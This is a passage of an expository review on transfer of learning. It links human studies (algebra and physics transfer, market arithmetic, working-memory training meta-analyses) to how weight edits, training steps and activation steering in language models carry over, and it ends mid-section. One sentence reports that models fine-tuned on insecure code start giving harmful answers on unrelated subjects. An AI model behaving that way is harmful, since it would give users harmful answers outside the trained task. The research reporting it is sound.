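The experiments used two school topics with the same mathematics. Arithmetic progressions are sequences that grow by a constant amount, and constant acceleration means that speed grows by a constant amount each second. In one algebra problem, a tree's diameter grows steadily from 8 to 56 millimetres in 24 months, and the task is to find how much it grows each month. In the matching physics problem, a racing car speeds up steadily from 44 to 55 metres per second in 11 seconds, and the task is to find its acceleration. Both are solved by subtracting the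 first value from the last and dividing by the number of months or seconds, which gives 2 millimetres per month and 1 metre per second each second.

Six able ninth-graders studied the algebra topic and six studied the physics topic until they had mastered it. The next day, each student got three problems from the other topic, presented as a pretest for a new chapter. The algebra students used the method they had learned on 13 of their 18 physics problems. The physics students used theirs on only 2 of their 18 algebra problems, and the same student solved both of those problems.

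Both groups got 94% of the new problems right, so their answers alone would not have revealed this difference. (Bassok and Holyoak counted an answer as correct if the only mistake was a slip in calculation, such as miscounting the terms.) The physics students mostly used methods they had known before the experiment, such as adding up the terms one by one, which was slow when a problem asked for a total. They spent almost four minutes on such a problem, while the algebra students spent about two minutes on the physics equivalent.

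Bassok and Holyoak attribute the asymmetry to differences in when students think a method applies. Algebra students learn to use the formulas for anything that grows by a constant amount, which clearly includes a car's speed. Physics students learn to use them for moving objects, so the formulas don't seem to apply to a tree's growth. In production-rule terms, the two groups learned nearly the same action but with different conditions. The theory of shared parts can accommodate this result if a rule's conditions count as part of the rule, but not if we count only the steps in each solution.

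The one physics student who made the connection did so slowly. She said the tree's growth was something like acceleration and treated its first diameter as a "beginning speed". On the next problem, about metal rods, she spoke more generally of a "first amount". This fits a suggestion that Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe, that using an analogy successfully helps people form a schema for later problems.

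Six students per group is very few, but two larger experiments support parts of the explanation. In one, 22 college students learned the algebra from examples about only money, only people or only motion. Those with money or people examples used the method on 75% of motion problems, and those with motion examples used it on 85% of problems about money or people. Students therefore did not need varied examples to apply the method to a new subject, and learning from motion examples did not limit their use of it to physics as long as they learned it as algebra.

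In the other experiment, 32 high-school students learned the algebra and then tried the physics problems. Those who had just read an explanation of speed and acceleration used the algebraic method on 35% of the problems, compared with 59% for those who had read a general introduction to physics or only a short heading. The explanation contained no competing formula, but it apparently made the physical details seem important, so students were less likely to recognise a familiar calculation.

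### Arithmetic in markets and classrooms

Laboratory puzzles test solutions that people learned minutes or days earlier. *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) examined skills that children in India had practised for years. The researchers surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren in Delhi who had no experience of selling.

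The researchers sent buyers to the market stalls without telling the children it was a test. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, nearly always doing the arithmetic in their heads. Yet only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, although most had stayed in school long enough to learn this.

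In Delhi, the researchers gave both groups a word problem about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys two vegetables. The children had to work out how much he had left without using pen and paper. On the first try, 36% of the working children and 1% of the schoolchildren got it right. On abstract subtraction and division, with pen and paper allowed, the schoolchildren did better, 59% to 45%.

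The two groups calculated in different ways. Working children often broke a hard calculation into easier ones, for example by treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many schoolchildren wrote out long additions or tally marks even for simple multiplications. The working children's choice of method also depended on the format of the problem. In Delhi, none of them used pen and paper for real sales, but 58% did for school-style problems. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that these problems made them switch to written methods they had never properly learned.

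Hints, incentives and encouragement made little difference here. Suggesting that the working children imagine an abstract problem in a familiar setting, or that they round the numbers, did not improve their answers. Schoolchildren who received hints on the word problem did no better than those who only got a second chance. Money for correct answers did not help the working children at the market, encouragement did not improve their abstract subtraction, and prizes did not help the schoolchildren. Most readers of the general's story had a usable solution and merely failed to think of it, but these children do not seem to have had one.

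The 1% figure needs care because the ban on pen and paper particularly disadvantaged the schoolchildren. In an earlier part of the study, another group of Delhi schoolchildren solved 96% of hypothetical market purchases when they could write and had unlimited time, while working children solved 76%. School arithmetic carried over to questions about markets under those conditions, but failed when children had to do several steps in their heads. The groups also differed in other ways, since children were not randomly assigned to work or school. The working children in the earlier part, for example, were about one grade behind.

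### Predictions for a repaired skill

The three explanations lead to different expectations about an internal fix, such as a weight edit that corrects the August question.

If carry-over depends on shared parts, the fix should help with every question that uses the repaired step and with no others, regardless of how similar the questions look. A researcher could predict which tasks the fix would help by identifying the components each task uses, much as Singley and Anderson counted rules.

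If carrying a solution over depends on learning a principle, the best test is a question that needs a different correction. A model that has only learned to move its answers back by one month resembles the boys who kept using the correction for twelve inches of water. Questions where the original model was off by two months would reveal this, but more questions with the one-month error would not.

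A repaired procedure could be in the model but go unused when the wording changes, if using it depends on recognising that it applies. To test this, the researcher could add a reminder to the prompt, such as "this is like the earlier question about August". The reminder must not explain the calculation, because that would teach the procedure rather than test whether the model already had it. The unrepaired model should get the same reminder to show how much the reminder helps without the repair, just as Gick and Holyoak tested people who had not read the story. If only the repaired model improves, the fix does work with the new wording, but the model needed the reminder to use it.

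Testing in only one direction may also give a misleading result, as it would have in the algebra experiment. A fix developed on plain sums might improve month questions even if a fix developed on month questions does nothing for plain sums. The physics students got the right answers by an older method, and a model might likewise answer a variant correctly without using the repair. The researcher therefore has to check whether the repaired components contribute to the new answer, as well as compare answers from before and after the fix.

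## Meta-analyses of human training, and how far the comparison with models holds

The experiments on analogies and arithmetic each tested whether one solution carried over from one problem to another. Researchers have also run hundreds of trials on the broader question of whether practising one demanding task improves a person's mental abilities in general. The most studied programmes train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. People repeat memory exercises for a few weeks, and researchers then test them on tasks they have not practised.

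Most of these trials are small, with a median of about 20 people per group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect, so a single positive or null result is weak evidence.

### What a meta-analysis pools

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. The studies use different tests, so researchers first put the results on a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is

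$$g \approx \frac{\text{gain of the trained group} - \text{gain of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores before training}}$$

If the trained group improves by 8 points, the control group improves by 5, and scores have a standard deviation of 10, then *g* is about 0.3. The meta-analysis averages these values, giving more weight to larger studies. It also estimates how much results vary between studies beyond what chance would produce.

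Small studies can disagree purely by chance. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* describes a demonstration by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter, which uses 30 simulated studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer generated every result from the same true correlation of 0.33, yet only 19 of the studies found a significant correlation. Significant results were also more common in large organisations (83%) than in small ones (50%), a difference due entirely to chance.

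A second-order meta-analysis applies the same check to the averages of several meta-analyses, each covering a different population or kind of training. If these averages differ no more than they would by chance, they give no evidence that some programmes work better than others.

### Gains on memory tasks and beyond

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Their first analysis measured the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks, which they count as near transfer. The second measured its effect on far-transfer tests, such as reasoning, processing speed and language. The third added the far-transfer effects of video games, music lessons, chess and exergames (games that involve physical exercise).

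They ran each analysis with and without two precautions. The first was to keep only trials with an active control group, whose members also did something engaging and mentally demanding. People may do better on a test simply because they expect training to help, and an active control group should share that expectation. The second was to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones.

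| Average effect (*g*) | All trials | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The near-transfer effect remains after both precautions but is small, at 0.19, which means the average trained person would score higher than roughly 58% of the control group. The effect also varies between populations. With both precautions, it was 0.49 in typically developing children and 0.14 in adults. The far-transfer averages differed between populations no more than chance would predict.

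The exact zero in the last column is partly due to how Sala and colleagues chose between estimates. They corrected for publication bias in several ways, and when the main test found no evidence of a positive effect, they generally used the estimate closest to zero. However, most of the drop does not depend on this rule, because keeping only the trials with active controls already lowers the far-transfer effect to 0.03 or 0.04. When they pooled all 134 of these samples directly, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.07, so a very small average benefit remains possible.

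Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near-transfer effect reflects a better memory. People with a larger working memory tend to reason better and do better at school, so if training enlarged it, their reasoning and schoolwork should improve too. They think people instead learn how to do a certain kind of memory task.

The gains from working memory training shrink as the test becomes less like the training. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) pooled 41 studies and found that gains on memory tasks were proportional to the similarity between the trained task and the test. On far-transfer tests, the effect size compared with active controls was 0.001. *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training* (Waris, Soveri and Laine, 2015), an experiment with 31 adults, found the same pattern within a single group, with the largest gains on a task of the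 kind participants had practised.

### Pooled results since 2024

*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of memory exercises, mindfulness, video games and physical activity. Working memory improved by 0.335 on average. All the tests measured working memory, so the average doesn't measure whether the improvement carries over to anything else.

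In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of exercise across 55 studies to see whether the direction of transfer matters. In span tasks, people recall a list after a short delay. In updating tasks, they keep revising what they hold in mind, for example by judging whether each letter matches the one shown two letters earlier.

Updating training improved span tasks by 0.176, but span training improved updating tasks by only 0.048. Fu and colleagues suggest that updating tasks are harder and require everything span tasks do and more, so training on them also covers span tasks. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.073). It was much larger in participants under 18 (0.362 against −0.056), but that comparison included only nine studies.

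Updating training also improved tests outside working memory by 0.120, compared with 0.008 for span training. This is compatible with the earlier finding of no far transfer, because the 0.120 combines trials with active and passive controls. Sala and colleagues got the same 0.12 before they separated the two kinds of trial.

The newest evidence on older people is too limited to support firm conclusions. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) covers people with mild cognitive impairment. Across six trials, the immediate near-transfer effect was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50.

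### The dispute over music lessons

An active control group can also make a comparison unfair. *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of children's music lessons, which had found an overall effect size of 0.184 on cognitive and school tests, but only 0.056 when the control group was active.

Bigand and Tillmann noticed that some control groups had practised the skill the researchers then tested. For example, some children had lessons in recognising the sounds of words and then were tested on it. The original analysis left out musical tests, on which the music group would have had the same advantage. If the two groups did equally well on the language test, music lessons might have helped as much as direct practice, or neither might have helped.

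When Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, the overall effect rose to 0.208. It rose to 0.234 when they also removed studies without a test before training and a few results with an outsized influence. They conclude that music training has a small but real far-transfer effect.

The objection is sound, but these figures don't establish that conclusion. Both combine active and passive controls, so they should be compared with the original 0.184, not with 0.056. The type of control group no longer made a significant difference, but that doesn't show it made none. On the 21 removed comparisons, music did slightly worse than direct practice (difference −0.126, confidence interval −0.350 to 0.099). That interval is compatible with music being as good as direct practice or clearly worse.

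Bigand and Tillmann also call for re-examining the second-order analysis, which used an earlier version of the music data. Correcting those data would affect the analysis of all programmes but not the one limited to memory training, which includes no music studies.

The case for active controls is open to question. *How the Design of Technology-Mediated Cognitive Training Paradigms Impacts Efficacy* (2026), a review of training for childhood cancer survivors, cites a meta-analysis in which more convincing placebos did not consistently produce larger gains. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control.

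### Other kinds of distance

In the pooled trials, "far" means that the test measures a different ability. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy shows how much this leaves out. Three of their nine dimensions concern what a person carries over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether success means greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach, and whether the person must recall the right method or merely carry it out. The other six concern the situation:

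| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | mouse and rat | science and art |
| Physical setting | same room at school | school and the beach |
| Time | same session | years later |
| Purpose | both academic | academic and play |
| Social setting | both alone | alone and in society |
| Format | both written, same format | lecture and wood carving |

A test can be near to the training on one dimension and far from it on another. The students who faced the tumour problem a week later in a different room were tested further from their training in time and place, although the problem was the same. Sala and colleagues used only tests taken right after training, so their result covers distance between abilities but not distance in time.

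In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) criticize most tests of transfer for giving people a new problem and no chance to look anything up, ask questions or try again. They call this "sequestered problem solving" and argue that earlier learning may help people learn the next thing faster, which such tests don't measure.

In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to protect bald eagles, and both groups' plans were poor. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, and the college students asked about the ecosystem that eagles depend on. Someone who saw only the plans might have concluded that years of education had made no difference.

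They also describe an experiment in which some students analysed data from psychology studies and others summarised a text about the same studies. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had analysed the data were much better at predicting the results of a new study. Students who analysed the data but did not hear the lecture did poorly, so the analysis helped only when the lecture followed it.

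A one-off test can therefore miss a real benefit, but showing that memory training has one would require evidence that trained people later learn other things faster.

### Lessons for testing an internal fix

Internal fixes need active controls too, even though models don't have the expectations that can affect results in human training. Almost any disturbance can change some of a model's answers, and a few of those changes will be corrections. A researcher who adds a steering vector should therefore also test a random vector of the same length, and one who switches off 1% of a model's MLP rows should also test switching off a random 1%. Another useful control is to let the model try again without the fix, as the study of failed reasoning traces showed.

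Another lesson from the music dispute is that the control's training must be as far from the test as the fix is. Suppose a researcher repairs a circuit on month questions, then compares the repaired model with a copy trained directly on weekday questions. If both do equally well on weekdays, the repair may have carried over very well, even though the comparison shows no advantage for it. The comparison could still help the researcher choose a method, but it cannot measure carry-over.

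The memory trials also show that gains on near tests can be mistaken for a general improvement in memory. According to *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024), a review of such trials, some earlier meta-analyses overstated the gains by counting untrained versions of the training exercise as tests of working memory. The equivalent test for a language model is a rewording of the repaired question. Researchers should report results separately for each degree of similarity to the original task, because a single average can hide a steep decline in gains as tasks become less similar.

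The experiments with people also suggest basing a fix on varied examples. Comparing two stories helped readers notice an analogy, and the repair of the parentheses error favoured components that worked for several counts. But variety alone is not enough, because Han and colleagues averaged their steering vector over many different problems and it still left most failures uncorrected.

Bransford and Schwartz's objection suggests a further test. A model repaired on months may still fail on weekdays but learn them from fewer examples than an unrepaired copy. A researcher could train both on weekday questions and compare how quickly they improve.

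### Where the comparison breaks down

People learn through practice, whereas a researcher applies a fix to a model directly. Someone who practises a memory exercise may also pick up a strategy, become more patient with tests or learn when to guess. A weight edit cannot produce these side benefits because it changes only the weights the researcher selected. But if two tasks use the same component, repairing it can affect both, even if the model does not detect that they are alike. The near-zero far-transfer effect in people therefore does not predict how well internal fixes will transfer. Retraining a circuit is an intermediate case, since the model learns from examples but only the chosen weights can change.

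Researchers can also copy and reset a model. Psychologists need control groups because they cannot test the same person with and without training, and people often improve just by taking a test twice. With a language model, researchers can repair one copy, leave another alone and give both the same questions. They can then undo the repair and try a different one.

A trial with 40 participants has a sample of 40 learners, but an experiment that puts 1,000 questions to one repaired model has a sample of one. Its results may be precise for that model and still not hold for other models.

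Researchers can also look inside a model, whereas Sala and colleagues could only infer what people had learned by looking at which tests those people failed to improve on.

Human judgements of similarity are the least reliable part of the comparison. Gobet and Sala give algebra and geometry as an example of near transfer and algebra and Chinese as an example of far transfer, and consider most cases easy to classify. People can agree on this because they learn these subjects in similar ways, often at school. A language model learns all of them by predicting text, and its tasks may share components for reasons a teacher would not recognise. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, 9.11 may be closer to a date or a Bible verse than to 8.12.

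## Theory: how far a change inside a network reaches

A neural network is a mathematical function with known weights, so a researcher can calculate, at least roughly, how a change made for one question affects the answer to another. The calculations differ for training steps, weight edits and activation edits, but together they show what a fix needs in order to carry over.

### A training step on one question

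Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. To lower the loss, training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let *g* be the gradient for the original question *x*, *g′* the gradient for a variant *x′*, and ε the step size. The step changes the weights from *W* to *W* − ε*g*. To find its effect on the variant, multiply the change in each weight by the variant's sensitivity to that weight, and add up the results:

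$$\mathcal{L}(x';\, W-\varepsilon g) - \mathcal{L}(x';\, W) = -\varepsilon\, (g\cdot g') + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The dot product *g*·*g′* multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. If the dot product is positive, the step improves the variant too. If it is zero, the variant stays about the same, and if it is negative, the variant gets worse.

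Suppose a model has only three weights: one for adding, one for converting sums to months and one for converting sums to weekdays. The August question has the gradient (1, 2, 0) and a weekday question has (1, 0, 2). With a step size of 0.1, a step on the August question lowers that question's loss by 0.5 and the weekday question's loss by only 0.1, because the two questions share only the adding weight. If the August error came entirely from the conversion to months, its gradient would be (0, 2, 0) and the weekday question would not improve.

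The dot product is the same in both directions, so a step on either question helps the other by the same amount. Carry-over between text editors can still be lopsided, as Singley and Anderson's theory predicts. If each rule has one weight with a gradient entry of 1, the smaller editor uses 50 weights and the larger one uses the same 50 plus 50 more. A step on either editor then lowers the other's loss by 50ε. That is as much as a step on the smaller editor would lower its own loss, but only half of the 100ε by which a step on the larger editor would lower its own.

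*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) derived the formula and measured gradient alignment, mainly in image classifiers. Gradients were well aligned for images of the same class. They were also aligned, to a lesser degree, for images from related classes, although the training labels did not mention these broader groups. When the networks began to overfit, fitting details of the training images that did not help with new ones, alignment fell towards zero even within a class. Carry-over therefore depends on what the network has already learned as well as on how similar the inputs are. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient similarity in language models correlates with whether editing a fact changes related answers, but did not show that it causes the change.

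*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version of Ren and Sutherland's 2024 formula for language models. The formula splits training's effect on the variant's first token into three factors: how wrong the model was on the trained question, how well the gradients of the two questions' token scores align, and how far a change in scores shifts the probabilities for the variant. With the same alignment, correcting a bigger error therefore affects the variant more.

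For a single weight matrix, the alignment also splits into factors. Let *k* be the list of numbers the matrix receives at one token, and let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Then

$$g\cdot g' = (k\cdot k')\,(d\cdot d')$$

The first factor measures whether the matrix receives similar inputs for the two questions, and the second measures whether its output needs similar changes. A step carries over through this matrix only if both factors are well above zero. (The exception is when both are negative, which means that opposite inputs need opposite corrections.) When researchers retrain only a circuit, as Liu and colleagues did, only the chosen weights contribute to the dot product.

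### A ROME edit

ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), changes one weight matrix in a single calculation. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that turns an input, called a key, into an output, called a value. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME first computes the key for "Space Needle" by running the model on the name after each of 50 short random passages and averaging the layer's activations at the name's last token. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

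If *k*\* is this key and *v*\* the new value, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other memories. The change is called rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Multiplying the added matrix by the key *k* of any other input gives the effect on that input:

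$$(\hat W - W)\,k = m(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad m(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit therefore shifts the output of this matrix along the same line for every input, by an amount proportional to the match *m*(*k*) between the input's key and the edited key.

In a two-dimensional example, the layer's two outputs are its support for Seattle and for Paris. Before the edit, the Space Needle's key (1, 0) produces (4, 0). The edit replaces this output with the new value (0, 4). For simplicity, let *C* be the identity matrix, which leaves keys unchanged. The keys below are invented.

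| Prompt | Key | Match | Change in support for Seattle and Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Space Needle is in the city of" | (1, 0) | 1 | −4, +4 |
| "To visit the Space Needle, fly to" | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | −3.6, +3.6 |
| "Seattle's best-known landmark is the" | (0.05, 1) | 0.05 | −0.2, +0.2 |

The paraphrase gets 90% of the edit. Its key is slightly different because attention has already mixed in the words before the name. The reversed question gets only 5%, because its key comes from its subject, Seattle. Even a better match would not help much, since the edit supplies a city and the answer should be a landmark. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores the two directions of such a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits.

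Although the push varies smoothly with the match, the answer changes all at once. Suppose that, for some paraphrase, the model scores Seattle 4 points above Paris before the edit, and nothing else affects the answer. The edit shifts this gap towards Paris by 8 times the match, so the answer becomes Paris only if the match is above 0.5. A stronger edit would also change the answer for weaker matches, including some from unrelated subjects. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as two limits for an edit of a given strength: every rewording must match the edited key by at least a certain amount, and every unrelated input must match it by less than a second amount.

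They found that real keys often violate both. When they renamed a subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the match in LLaMA-2 usually dropped from 1 to below 0.4. ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61%. A passage about basketball that ended in "Kobe" had a key very close to Michael Jordan's, so an edit to Jordan could also affect Kobe Bryant. The paraphrase in the table is an easy case because it keeps the name "Space Needle".

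How far an edit carries over also depends on the layer where it is made. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared keys from original and reworded prompts in the model GPT-J. The keys' average cosine similarity (1 means they point in the same direction) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME edits also carried over less and less at later layers. In one set of questions, the edited model answered 92.5% of reworded questions correctly after an edit at layer 5, but 31.7% after one at layer 20.

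Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to the match in the formula, because *C*⁻¹ gives less weight to features that many keys share. For example, an edited key might be (1, 1) and another key (0.2, 1). If the second feature is common in ordinary text, so that *C* is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the match is 0.36. Without *C*, it would be 0.6. The decline that He and colleagues measured fits the theory, but an edit in a late layer can also fail because it comes after the layers where the model would use the fact.

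### Editing a condition or an answer

The effect of editing an activation depends on which later steps use it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a computation correctly describes what happens inside a network. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues assign each variable in the simple description to a group of activations. The description is correct if changing a variable and changing its group of activations always have matching results.

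Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple description of how a network solves it has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and a final step that compares them. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". A researcher can then replace the activations assigned to the first variable with those from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the description is right, the network should now answer "true", because neither pair counts as matching. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and they score a description by how often its prediction agrees with the network's answer.

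The same reasoning applies to two questions that depend on one condition. Suppose a model uses condition C, whether a count of months runs past December, in two places:

The network uses the start month and the gap to compute C, which is whether the date falls past December. C then feeds two paths. Path A computes which month it is, subtracting 12 from the sum of the start month and the gap if C is true. Path B computes whether it is still the same year.

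(if C, answer "no")
```

For August plus six months, the sum is 14 and C should be "yes". If the model sets C to "no", it gets both questions wrong. Changing C to "yes" corrects both answers, because both paths use C. A researcher could instead add a push towards "February" on path A. This corrects the month, but the model still answers that a six-month contract starting in August ends in the same year.

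The two edits have the same effect on the original question, so telling them apart requires a different test. One option is to ask another question that depends on C. Another is to keep the edit but change what the model has to do next. For example, if the gap is seven months instead of six, a model with the corrected condition should answer "March", whereas a strong enough push on path A would still produce "February".

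Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this second kind of test. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to follow a series of moves and write down its state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They reversed the model's internal record of this bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of test cases, versus about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the next state changed accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited value.

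### Four requirements for carry-over

For a fix to improve a variant, all of the following must hold:

1. The variant runs through the edited part of the model.
2. The edit changes the quantity that the variant needs.
3. The variant's inputs trigger the edit.
4. No other route through the model compensates for the change.

If the variant does not run through the edited weights, its gradient there is zero, and so is the dot product. Sometimes the variant does run through the edited layer, but not at the point where the model needs the fact. He and colleagues tested questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", which require the model to identify the building and then its country. When they edited the fact needed for the first step, the model answered 28.3% of such questions correctly after an edit at layer 5 and 3.3% after an edit at layer 20. For the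 second step, layer 20 did better, with 10.0% against 3.9% for layer 5. Putting copies of the fact in six layers raised the average over both steps from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%. But the share of facts about similar subjects that stayed intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

A circuit diagram may not show every part of the network that a variant of a task uses. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found separate circuits for tasks such as counting through weekdays, months and musical notes. For a typical pair of tasks, only about 12% of the neurons in either circuit belonged to both. While the model worked on one task, they switched off neurons from the other task's circuit, then inserted those neurons' activations from the other task. This often restored much of the lost performance, provided that both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction.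 They counted only cases in which switching off the neurons had a noticeable effect, so the model was using neurons that were mostly outside the circuit for the task at hand. Switching off the edited part and checking whether performance on the variant drops is therefore a safer test than comparing circuit diagrams.

The factor *d*·*d′* in the gradient formula reflects whether the edit changes the right quantity, as does the difference between editing C and pushing the model towards "February". In Desai and Pendharkar's experiment, activations for the wrong number of steps restored much less than those for the right number, even though both came from the same neurons.

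The trigger corresponds to *k*·*k′* for a training step and to the match *m*(*k*) for a ROME edit. A steering vector added to every input needs no trigger, so it can reach further than a weight edit, but it also affects inputs that should stay the same.

Other components can compensate for an edit because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and editing one leaves the others in place. They may keep contributing to an error the edit was meant to repair, or restore a behaviour it was meant to remove, as in self-repair. Yan and colleagues argue that even within the edited layer, ROME adds a new memory that outweighs the old one without erasing it. He and colleagues found the original answer among the edited model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. That fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because a model might assign Seattle a high probability as a landmark's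 location even if it had never stored where the Space Needle is.

### Counterparts in human learning

For a fix to reach a variant, the variant must run through the edited part, which corresponds to Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements. The fix must also change the right quantity, which is close to what Judd meant by understanding a principle. Once C is right, a model can work out a new month, much as the boys who understood refraction could adjust to a new depth. But an internal fix can change the right quantity without giving the model a general principle, as long as the variant uses the corrected value.

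The trigger corresponds to a person noticing that an old solution applies. Gick and Holyoak's hint helped people notice this, and a reminder in a prompt might similarly bring the variant's key closer to the edited one. But a ROME edit takes effect on any input with a similar key, including some that a person would never confuse with the original.

None of the three explanations of human transfer includes anything like compensation. Bassok and Holyoak's physics students fell back on older methods, but they used these instead of the new one. In a model, the old and new routes can run at the same time and have opposite effects on the same answer.

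### Limits of the theory

The gradient formula describes one small step, but retraining takes many, and the gradients change between them. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that alignment stays nearly constant in very wide networks trained in small steps. It also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during language model retraining. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty for moving away from the original weights can keep retraining within the range where such approximations work.

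Without that kind of stability, gradients measured before a change may not predict its effects. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested whether gradients link the code examples to these answers, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. For one Qwen model, the score was 0.552 before the training and 0.604 after it. The difference is small, but it suggests that checking the original model would have given little warning.

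The ROME formula is exact for the edited matrix, but the matrix's output then passes through nonlinear layers. A neuron in a later layer may respond only above a certain threshold, so 90% of the edit could change the answer as much as the whole edit would, or not at all. Yan and colleagues derived their limits by assuming that the edited layer affects the answer through only one attention layer, which is a big simplification.

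To use causal abstraction, researchers must first propose the variables. Geiger and colleagues point out that if two inputs produce the same activations even though a proposed variable should differ between them, the description is wrong. A patch can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

A description may also fit only the questions used to test it. With gaps of up to twelve months, a count can pass December at most once, so a yes-or-no condition is enough to decide whether to subtract 12. Twenty months after October, the count has passed December twice, and a model that subtracts 12 only once gets 18 instead of 6, for June.

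## Comparing circuits across versions of the same task

Researchers can check in advance whether a variant of a task uses the edited part of a model by finding a circuit for each version and comparing the two. Several groups have done this since 2024 and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights, has about 80,000 edges.

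The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In the two-name task, one prompt might end "John gave a drink to" and the other "Anna gave a drink to". In the Anna version, neither John nor Mary occurs twice, so the prompt gives the model little basis for predicting Mary over John. Researchers run the model on the John version but replace the signal along one edge with the signal from the Anna version. The edge matters if this replacement makes the model favor Mary less.

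ACDC tests the edges one at a time and removes each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG, a faster method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, averages the estimates over many examples and keeps the edges with the largest effects. The edges that remain under either method form the circuit.

### Overlap and faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the edges they share. Jaccard similarity divides this count by the number of edges that occur in at least one of the circuits:

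$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and the other has c, d, e and f, they share two of six edges, so the similarity is 0.33. Size also affects the result, so a 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit has a similarity of only 0.5.

The other approach is to test whether a circuit does the job. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own:

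$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures the behaviour, for example by subtracting John's score from Mary's. *m*(*G*) is its value in the full model, *m*(*C*) is its value when only the circuit's edges carry activations from the John version, and *m*(∅) is its value when no edges do. If these values are 3, 2.4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.8. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit gives the right answer a larger margin than the full model does. To compare two versions of a task, researchers find a circuit on one and compute its faithfulness on the other.

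### Evidence that versions use different circuits

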